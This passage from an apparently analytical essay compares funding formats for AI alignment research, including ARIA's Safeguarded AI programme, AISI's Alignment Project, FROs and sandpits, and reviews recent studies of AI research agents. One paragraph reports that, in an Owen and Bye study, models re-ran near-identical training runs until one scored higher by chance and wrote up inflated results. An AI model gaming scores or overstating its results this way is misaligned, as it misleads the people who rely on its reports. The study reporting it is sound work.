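| Research on society and governance | Part of the remaining £12 million | Six teams |
| Software and user interfaces | £14.2 million | Went ahead |
| Machine learning | £1 million for planning, then £18 million | Planning went ahead, but ARIA cancelled the main award |
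| Applications | £5.4 million, then £8.4 million | Early projects continued, but ARIA dropped the second call |

The £12 million is the £59 million minus the other sums, so it may include other costs. ARIA (2025) gave itself the option to stop the software projects after twelve months. Dalrymple wanted the theorists to be even more flexible and expected them to change problems quarterly or even monthly if that made sense.

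This was an attempt to fund theory under a programme manager without requiring a fixed result from each theorist. Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work. The projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page include category theory, neural network verification and Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning-theoretic AI safety, which is close to the theory of agents. Kosoy's project is one of the seven that have closed, though "closed" may simply mean finished.

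### An £18 million award that nobody received

The machine-learning award, the programme's largest grant, would have given one non-profit £18 million over two years to develop AI systems that could write world models, reason from them, check plans for safety and train controllers. It would have looked much like an FRO, with one team, one technical goal and a time limit. The main difference is that the team would have worked in secret, because Dalrymple thought its methods could also help people misuse AI.

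ARIA used staged funding for the award. On 2 April 2025 it invited four-page proposals for planning grants, which were due four weeks later, and it planned to reply on 30 May. It offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with one or two people working full-time for three and a half months. Teams could discuss their plans at least twice with Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and the programme's scientific director. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for these grants, ARIA warned that it might not fund anyone at the next stage if no team gave it enough confidence.

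By late June ARIA had funded a handful of teams, and it opened the £18 million competition to them and everyone else. It asked for 30 to 50 pages by 1 October, including answers to five technical and nine organisational questions. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million in outside funding, conditional on winning. ARIA would not let companies or universities host the work directly, so many applicants would have had to design a new charity or other non-profit.

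ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains why nobody won. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. Dalrymple now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce. When Dalrymple told colleagues that they would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

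ARIA published the interview on 28 November 2025, but the decision may date from late September or early October, since Dalrymple recalls that it came around the time applications closed.

### Whether the decision was right

The forecast behind the cancellation has held up well so far, at least for software. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme's second thesis, cites a test in which a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But writing software is only part of what the cancelled team would have done. A more direct test would have current models build a world model of a real power grid and find proofs about a controller for it, then measure how much specialist training still improves the results.

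Cancelling was also much cheaper than letting the team start. The planning grants cost at most £1 million, about 6% of the main award, and let ARIA find out more before committing. If ARIA had set up the organisation a year earlier, its staff might have been halfway through a project that general models were overtaking. Any alignment FRO faces this risk if it is pursuing an ability that AI companies are also pursuing.

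But this decision was much easier than stopping a project already under way, because there were no staff to dismiss and no results to argue about. ARPA-E ended only about 6% of its projects early, and the ARIA case does not show that a manager with the same powers would be more willing to stop a project once a team had started work.

The timing was poor because METR published its trend in March 2025, before ARIA invited applications for the planning grants. ARIA had also thought about the issue, since it asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do and to predict how much general AI progress would add by 2027. It could have asked its own staff the same questions in the spring and warned applicants that rapid progress might make the whole award unnecessary, which is different from warning them that no team might be good enough.

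Doubts about the strength of the teams may also have contributed to the cancellation. In the original thesis, Dalrymple listed as an open question whether the programme would attract strong enough participants in the UK for the machine-learning work. Before the cancellation, the programme team had been able to meet the funded teams and hear their plans. Dalrymple attributed the decision to AI progress, which may well be the whole explanation, but an outsider cannot tell whether an outstanding team would have changed the result.

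ARIA steered the programme well but opened the large competition at the wrong time. The original plan was a more reasonable bet than it now looks. In early 2024 it was hard to know how soon general models would be able to do this work, and the plan already relied on adapting those models instead of building new ones from scratch.

The mistake hurt applicants too. If ARIA funded five teams, they spent a combined 17 to 35 months of full-time work on their plans. ARIA paid for that time, but applicants without a planning grant had to do similar work at their own expense. Teams had also asked donors to promise money and, ideally, researchers to promise to join, and those people may be less willing to do so next time. Some of the work may still be useful, since ARIA let teams publish their answers about how to govern such an organisation.

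### A new director and a new purpose

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover, after almost three years, as normal in a system where directors typically serve three-year terms. Ammann already understood the projects and knew the researchers, which matters when a programme has less than two years left. But someone who helped to shape the original plan is less likely than an outsider to question what remains of it.

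In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis explaining that ARIA had moved the £18 million into a larger and faster effort to build the tools. Ammann also dropped one of Dalrymple's main hopes, which was to persuade companies and governments that they could restrict powerful AI to use behind gatekeepers, reach safety within 15 years and still get more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. That would have made cooperation rational in a simple game-theoretic model. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and wants to make society more resilient instead.

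In practice, this means tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it works correctly. ARIA dropped its second funding call, on applications such as power grids and supply chains, and prioritised cybersecurity. ARIA explains that the applications work had assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that AI progress had disproved this. If anyone can use such systems, a gatekeeper around some of them is less valuable, and stronger defences are more urgent.

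Cybersecurity suits a programme manager better than the original goal. A manager can set a clear target, such as a firewall with a proof of specified security properties, and hire hackers to attack the result. DARPA had already shown that verified software could withstand this kind of attack, including on a manned helicopter. Dalrymple also expected cybersecurity to produce results sooner than physical infrastructure.

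The programme has, however, become narrower as alignment research. Secure software can stop an AI system from breaking into a power station, whatever the system is trying to do, but it does not make the system pursue what its developers intend or help them find out whether it does. ARIA has also moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

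The argument for cancelling the award could also apply to the tools, because AI companies may build better proof tools themselves if general AI improves fast enough. Dalrymple replies that the companies are looking for difficult tasks to train their models on, and that ARIA's free tools will provide such tasks. Models trained this way would become better at using the tools, which would make the tools more valuable. This is plausible, but a public safety programme would then be helping companies build more capable models. Under the original plan, the work with the most obvious potential for misuse would have stayed in a secure facility.

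There are some early results. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate theory projects, have co-written a paper on how to combine safety proofs for parts of a system into a proof for the whole. This is the kind of collaboration Dalrymple hoped for.

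None of this shows that the ARPA format produced work that wouldn't have existed otherwise. Capucci and Myers belong to a small mathematical field and might have worked together anyway. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who also lead theory projects, had published together on proofs about neural networks in 2021, three years before the programme began. ARIA probably let these researchers do more and gave them a reason to work toward a common set of tools, but nobody has compared them with similar researchers who had ordinary grants.

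The cybersecurity work has barely started. ARIA closed its first call on 1 July 2026 and said afterwards that it would announce the winners in the coming months. It now accepts applications at any time and reviews them every quarter. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. Outsiders will be able to judge the results more easily than those of most alignment research, provided ARIA publishes both the successful and the failed attacks. Outsiders could also check whether the theorists have delivered the full definition of their language, which ARIA had scheduled for September 2026.

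### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. The short application included up to 500 words on the problem and proposed solution, 500 on results and timing, and 200 on the budget. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI invited researchers who had never worked on alignment, but also asked applicants for their five most relevant pieces of earlier work.

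AISI promised to move very quickly, according to AISI's *How to apply*:

| Step | Date | Weeks after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for short applications | 10 September 2025 | 0 |
| Promised decision on short applications | 17 September 2025 | 1 |
| Full applications due, after four weeks of help | 15 October 2025 | 5 |
| Promised final decisions | 5–19 November 2025 | 8–10 |
| Public announcement of awards | 20 February 2026 | 23 |

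The public announcement came three months after the last promised date. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents the grants as awarded that day, at the end of an AI summit in India. Applicants may have heard earlier, so the delay could be shorter. Even 23 weeks is much shorter than the 13 months of UKRI's cross-council competition, but an answer in February would have come too late for a researcher who had planned to start in December.

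AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. If one person spent 15 minutes on each, reading them all would take 200 hours, which five people working full-time could do in the five working days after the deadline. Three readers per application would require 15 people. This is possible only if the readers are ready to start and nobody needs a second opinion from a busy specialist.

The short applications decided most outcomes. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 of them, about one in eight, passed a quick first reading and reached the shortlist, and that 60 of those (59%) won funding. If AISI's readers overlooked a strange but excellent idea, they almost certainly did so at the first stage, when they had only a few pages to judge it by. AISI could check by having other experts reread a random sample of 50 rejected applications and counting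 how many they would have shortlisted.

Successful projects received between £50,000 and £1 million each. The average is uncertain because AISI's descriptions of the total differ. In February, AISI announced that new partners had raised the funding available to £27 million, but it later wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that more than £27 million had already been awarded. The average is about £450,000 if the 60 projects shared all of that money, and about £250,000 if they shared only the original £15 million.

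AI companies supplied some of the £27 million, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI. Each funder could score applications by its own criteria. That could protect unusual ideas, since a project that one funder dislikes may appeal to another, but it could also favour work that companies expect to be useful in their own products.

### Help before the final decision

The Alignment Project resembles a sandpit because of the four weeks between its short and full applications. In that time, AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helped improve the plan before the final assessment. Together they worked on how the project would contribute to alignment, how the team would carry it out and what it would cost.

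Otherwise the two formats differ a good deal. Applicants already had their ideas and usually their teams, so the process did little to bring strangers together. They could work from home with one sponsor, which should suit carers and quiet people better than a sandpit's five days in a hotel with competing applicants. The final panel was also independent of the sponsors, whereas sandpit mentors rank projects they have advised.

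Sponsors may still have narrowed the range of ideas. If they all had similar views about how research helps alignment, they could have made the 101 plans more alike before the panel saw them. AISI could check for this by comparing each short application with its final version. It could also have given half of the shortlisted applicants a sponsor and the other half written comments, then asked reviewers to score the plans without knowing which applicants had sponsors. That would have tested whether sponsors improved the plans, but not whether they improved the resulting research.

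The awards went to people from a wide range of fields. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method with more predictable results. The call attracted experts who do not usually apply for alignment grants. But Silverstein had already helped develop the training method, so the grant probably changed where the researchers applied it more than what they were working on.

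A third award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system designed to judge evidence without having aims of its own. Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed applications, but does not explain in its announcement how it handled this connection. It may have done so properly, but in a field this small, publishing the arrangements would take little effort and would reassure unsuccessful applicants.

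The format was harder to use for people without an institution. AISI invited independent teams to apply on its website, but its guidance required applicants to name a university, a registered non-profit or a company. AISI also normally paid monthly in arrears, after teams had reported on their milestones, and a theorist living on savings may not be able to wait for the money as a university can. The criteria also included track record, so this route was probably easier for a well-known economist than for an unknown theorist.

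It is too early to judge the research. The default project length was one year, so most projects that started after the February announcement should still be running. When results arrive, AISI could compare the 60 winners with the 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out. With groups of that size, it could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 46% of winners publishing an important result against 20% of the others. The comparison could test whether the money helped, but not whether the sponsors did, because both groups had sponsors.

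Funders' plans also changed after the awards. In February AISI promised a second round that summer. By August it thought a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An applicant who narrowly missed out and spent the spring improving their proposal may have had no obvious place to submit it.

### Resolution and the definition of an FRO

Resolution, founded in 2026 as Sequent, is a large team organised around one approach to alignment, whereas the Alignment Project made 60 separate grants. Like an FRO, Resolution can therefore divide up connected work without separate grants.

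But a large team with one approach is not necessarily an FRO. An FRO also has an end date, builds a particular tool, dataset or method, and gives it away. An approach to alignment is usually much less definite than such a product. If the approach failed, an ordinary research organisation could keep its staff and try another, whereas an FRO should hand over whatever was useful and close. Unless Resolution commits to a particular product and an end date, it is better described as a research institute with a single agenda.

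Resolution is also too new to provide evidence about the format. Even if it does excellent work, it will be hard to separate the benefit of a large team from the quality of the people it hired. A fair comparison would need to estimate what the same researchers might have achieved in universities, AI companies or several smaller groups.

### Refine and rapid grants

In 2022, Conjecture, an AI company in London, made a much smaller attempt to produce new alignment ideas. Its incubator, Refine, supported five people for about three months while they developed their own approaches. Adam Shimi, who ran it, hoped to make alignment research more varied rather than train more people to work on existing agendas. The participants met regularly and criticised one another's work, as at a sandpit, but they did not have to form teams or compete for a prize at the end.

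After the first cohort, Shimi published a retrospective and announced that Conjecture did not plan to run a second. One reason was that MATS, the larger training programme, was already training similar people well. This is an organiser's own account, but organisers rarely have a reason to understate their success, so the decision not to continue is fairly good evidence that Refine lacked a clear role of its own.

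Refine did help people who went on to do unusual work. Tamsin Leake, one of the five participants, later founded Orthogonal, a small organisation working on the theory of agents. Leake had been publishing ideas about alignment before the programme and might have continued without it. The programme had no comparison group, and with only five participants, one success or failure would change the apparent success rate by 20 percentage points.

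Rapid grants have the more modest aim of paying people before they give up or take another job. In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the online forum LessWrong, launched Lightspeed Grants with about $5 million, mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The programme offered a short application and quick answers for urgent requests. This could clearly help a theorist whose savings were about to run out. But a grant's effect on the research is harder to measure than its speed, because someone who urgently needs money may also be looking for it elsewhere.

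The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a group of individuals small budgets to make quick "speculation grants" between its main rounds. In the next main round, other evaluators consider the same organisations, which provides a check on the individuals' choices. Individuals whose choices the evaluators value can receive more money to grant, so people with good judgment can gain influence without the fund having to agree in advance on who they are.

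The check depends on the later evaluators being right. Someone who wants a larger budget has a reason to choose projects those evaluators will like, which may discourage the strange ideas that quick individual decisions are supposed to help. The fund could reduce this problem by also reviewing the projects after three or four years, when there would be some research to judge. That would delay the feedback, but it would reward people for spotting good work and not only for predicting their colleagues' opinions.

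### The missing alignment sandpit

No sandpit or ideas lab seems to have been devoted to alignment, but several programs use part of the format. AI Safety Camp puts people into research teams for a few months, and Apart Research runs weekend hackathons. ARIA has an online service where applicants for its cybersecurity grants can look for partners.

These events can show whether alignment researchers will work with people they have just met and whether the teams last. They show much less about how well mentors would choose between half-formed alignment projects if each decision involved several hundred thousand pounds.

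## Which format suits which kind of alignment research

Nobody has put the same alignment project through two formats, so a funder has to reason from what each format costs and what the money buys. Most of the cost of a sandpit goes on introducing people to each other. An FRO buys the full attention of a large team, and its funders commit most of the money before anyone knows whether the plan will work. A programme manager is worth a salary only if the manager can tell good results from bad ones. These costs suggest five questions:

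1. Can the goal be specified in advance? If not, an FRO may hire the wrong people, and a manager has nothing to measure progress against.
2. Does the work need people who have not met? If not, a sandpit is an expensive way to fund a team that already exists.
3. Does it need a large engineering team? If so, a collection of small grants will not build it.
4. Will early results show whether it is promising? If so, the funder can start small. If not, frequent reviews will mostly produce paperwork.
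5. How soon will AI progress make the plan obsolete? If a plan has 18 useful months left, a 13-month competition leaves five of them and a one-month decision leaves 17.

The table applies the questions to the four kinds of alignment work described at the start. Judgements marked D rest on direct evidence from alignment, those marked S on evidence from other sciences, and those marked R on reasoning alone.

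| | Theory of agents | Complexity theory | Tools for proving software correct | Tools and datasets for studying models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal known in advance? | No (R) | Once someone has stated the theorem (R) | Mostly (S) | For current models (R) |
| Needs strangers? | Rarely (R) | Yes (R) | A few (R) | A few (R) |
| Large engineering team? | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (S) | A small one (R) |
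| Informative early results? | Rarely (R) | Sometimes (D) | Yes (S) | Yes (R) |
| Obsolete soon? | Proofs yes, definitions less so (R) | Proofs yes, choice of problem less so (R) | Parts of it (D) | Yes (R) |
| Best-fitting format | Manager who chooses but does not steer (S) | Sandpit (S) | FRO (S) | Manager with one-year contracts (R) |
| Likely failure | Theorems that apply to no real system (R) | Old work under a new name (R) | General AI models overtake it (D) | Nobody maintains the tools (R) |
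| Cheaper alternative | Long individual grant (S) | Written call with expert sponsors (D) | Prize (R) | Ordinary review (R) |

Two-thirds of these judgements rest on reasoning alone, and a funder who knows a particular project well should feel free to overrule them.

### Choosing a format for each kind of work

Agent theorists usually cannot say in advance which definition will work, because finding it is most of the research. They rarely need a team and seldom have a way to test their ideas early. A programme manager who chose a few of them and left them alone for two or three years would suit them best. NSF's exploratory grants are some evidence for letting a manager choose without a technical target. The evidence for leaving people alone is weaker, because nobody can separate the effect of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long grants from the effect of how it selects people.

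Long individual grants from an existing fund would achieve much the same for less money. If a manager oversaw five theorists and earned the same as each of them, a sixth of the money would go to the manager. With so few people to fund, two reviewers with opposing views of the field could choose them instead. Under either arrangement, three years of funding may produce correct theorems that don't apply to any real system.

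Complexity theorists need an introduction more than money, so a sandpit fits them best. They are one of the few groups for which a event lasting several days may be worth paying for. But the Alignment Project attracted economists and physicists with a written call and expert sponsors. This is direct evidence that outsiders will come without a residential week, though not that they will do better research. A funder could try a written call first and hold a sandpit only on problems that attract no mixed teams.

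The main danger is that specialists will relabel their existing work as alignment research. Early results help only a little in detecting this because, as with debate, a flaw in the assumptions can take years to find. Each grant for a theorem should therefore include some money for testing its assumptions.

An FRO suits proof tools because the work needs many engineers and a team can test its software on small programs from the start. The Lean FRO is the closest precedent. General AI models may overtake parts of the work, as happened with ARIA's cancelled award, so the team should regularly compare its tools with an off-the-shelf model and stop building any part the model does as well. Hiring could also be harder than in other fields, because an alignment FRO would want many of the same engineers as the AI companies. Marblestone and colleagues have had little trouble attracting scientists,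 but they say FROs must work hard to compete with big technology companies for some highly paid posts.

A prize would cost less. The funder could offer it for a firewall with specified security properties and use a proof checker to determine who won. But winners would have no reason to document or maintain the code.

Tools for studying the inside of models may not need an FRO, because a group of about five engineers can build many of them and a five-year plan may outlast the kind of model it was written for. A programme manager could instead fund two or three small teams on one-year contracts and drop any tool that nobody used. They would need to keep some money for maintenance, or even popular tools would decay when the contracts ended. Ordinary review is a reasonable alternative for improving a tool that already has users, because reviewers can see that people use it and their caution about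 novelty does less harm to a conventional project.

### An idea that outgrows its first grant

Some projects should change format as they develop. Suppose a mathematician suspects that one can calculate how often a network will misbehave from its weights, without running it on millions of inputs. This would be most useful for rare failures, because testers would need about three million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million. So far the mathematician has a few pages of notes and no proof.

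At this stage the project needs one salary. A programme manager could approve $150,000 within a month, and in return the mathematician would write down which result would refute the idea. AI agents could start looking for that result immediately, because searching for small networks where the calculation fails is a well-defined task. The project is ready to grow when the mathematician has an exact statement, a proof for very small networks, and a question that somebody else has to answer. The manager asks a known critic before deciding whether the project has reached that point.

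The question might be whether the calculation becomes impossibly slow for large networks, which is a problem for a complexity theorist. If the mathematician already knows a suitable theorist, the funder can pay a second salary. If not, the funder should run a sandpit to find one. The sandpit's mentors should recommend a team, but someone who did not attend should also score a two-page version of the plan before the funder awards, say, $500,000 for a year.

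If the team then gets the method to work on small real models, a programme manager can set it a specific target. The team must estimate the frequency of a one-in-a-million fault planted in a model to within a factor of ten, using less computing than three million tests would take. The manager could spend $2 million on two rival versions for a year and stop the weaker one early. The manager should also test the obvious alternative, clever sampling with existing AI tools.

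A large engineering team makes sense only once a version has met the target on models of ordinary size and the remaining problem is making it fast and reliable enough for people outside the project to use. Fifteen people for three years would cost about $16 million at the typical rate for Convergent's organisations. The funder's board should decide whether to fund the team, once at least one outside group has agreed to try the tool. The manager has already staked a reputation on the idea and should not make this decision alone. The mathematician may be a poor choice of director and should be free to return to mathematics.

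If half of all such ideas passed each of the three decisions, one in eight would reach the FRO. The average cost of each idea the funder started would be

$0.15m + (0.5 × $0.5m) + (0.25 × $2m) + (0.125 × $16m) = $2.9m

The pass rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a funder with $40 million could afford to start work on more than a dozen ideas like this one.

The schedule is less encouraging. The first three grants would last about three years and the FRO another three. If each of the three later decisions took 13 months, waiting for them would add more than three years.

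### What AI systems can do unaided

AI systems could shorten the engineering in this example much more than the choice of what to prove. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

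Newer models also make people faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot with a single task, randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and asked them to speed up a training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

AI systems can now choose experiments better than experts on research problems with a clear score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts at designing experiments for eight machine-learning tasks, with the same AI agent doing all the coding. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with 2.3 times less computing time, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check. Some alignment problems share these features, such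 as how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic had nine AI researchers work on that problem in parallel and gave each a different direction.

AI systems have done much worse without a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in credits for each. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers firmly rejected both results. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. The human graders knew they were reading AI work, and two papers are a tiny sample, but a repeat with a different model failed in much the same ways.

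Agents can also mislead the people who rely on them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one the models had never seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

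Models are also weak at choosing between proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that graders preferred the newest models' study designs to a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly did not prefer the models' questions. The graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good, though.

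*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness in models' research proposals, which took the same broad directions that scientists went on to take but were much less similar in their concrete approaches. This measure of resemblance to human work is a poor guide to speculative research, because a brilliant and unusual proposal would also score badly.

All these results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

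### Smaller first grants and shorter plans

Cheaper trials make small first grants more attractive. In the earlier staged-funding example, the funder broke even if a good project was twice as likely as an average one to pass the first stage. If AI cut the cost of each first grant from £100,000 to £30,000, the same £10 million budget could fund 17 full grants after the first stage instead of ten. The funder would then break even if a good project was about 1.2 times as likely to pass, so even weak early evidence would justify the cost of the first grants.

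That saving depends on someone being able to trust the results. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing them, and revised fourteen others. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that faster coding adds little to total output if the other steps are a strict bottleneck. If people spend half their time choosing questions and checking answers, instant engineering would at most double their output.

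Small grants may also need to be larger than before. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is three times the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for a theorist. Most theorists could manage with much less, but a grant that covers only a salary might leave them unable to run the searches that would test their ideas.

AI systems are now solving extremely hard open problems in mathematics, so a funder of theoretical alignment research has less reason to pay someone for two years to prove a theorem that is already stated. It could instead offer a prize for a computer-checked proof and let anyone try, with or without AI. It would still need people to decide which definitions describe real systems, and nobody has shown that AI can do that well.

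Large fixed plans become riskier if they aim at something general AI models will probably soon do, but they can become more valuable if they help people check what AI produces. Checking a proof by computer would normally expose a sign error before publication, so demand for good proof tools should grow as AI writes more proofs. This favours an FRO that builds and maintains a proof checker over one that trains a specialised AI system to find proofs.

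### Whether short timelines favour speed

A funder who expects very powerful AI within a few years has a strong reason to decide quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an existing forecasting model, its median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive substitution, but if the date is right, about two years remain, and a 13-month competition would take more than half of that time before the research began.

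The extra months might improve the choice of projects very little. In the study by Baig and colleagues, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before discussing them, when chance would give about 50%. If experts disagree that much, a long effort to rank proposals mostly adds delay. The funder would do better to screen out the weak and dangerous ones, make many small grants within weeks, and give more money to the projects that work. Even a perfect choice made in 2028 would come too late to influence anything, whereas early results could shape the next round of projects.

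The same two years can also be a reason to make a few careful bets. There would be no time to repeat a failed large project, so anything that needs an engineering team has to start soon and with the right goal. AI systems will soon do many short, measurable projects for anyone who asks, so a grant for one may only get it done a few months earlier. Money would make more difference to work that takes years to mature, such as finding the right concepts or building tools that companies and governments trust.

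Many small grants would also use up experts' time. If 100 grants each produced four reports a year, and each report took two days to check, the checking would occupy three to four people full-time. In a field this small, those people could be running one of the large projects.

Experts' judgements can improve, too. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% once the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and only the judgements they felt strongly about were counted. Baig and colleagues compared each pair with a different pair who had discussed the proposals separately, so the researchers were not simply giving in to their discussion partners. However, part of the gain came from leaving out uncertain judgements. All the proposals were also for experiments, so agreement about theories of agents could well be lower.

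But the researchers got this improvement from a conversation, which takes hours. That weakens the case for a long competition, even for a funder who wants to choose carefully. A longer process is easier to justify for large projects, because a bad choice can occupy scarce engineers for years and a funder can learn a lot from a paid planning phase. A funder who is unsure about timelines could base the deadline on the size of the commitment, allowing a month to decide on the mathematician's $150,000 and perhaps six months, including a trial with outside users, for the $16 million.
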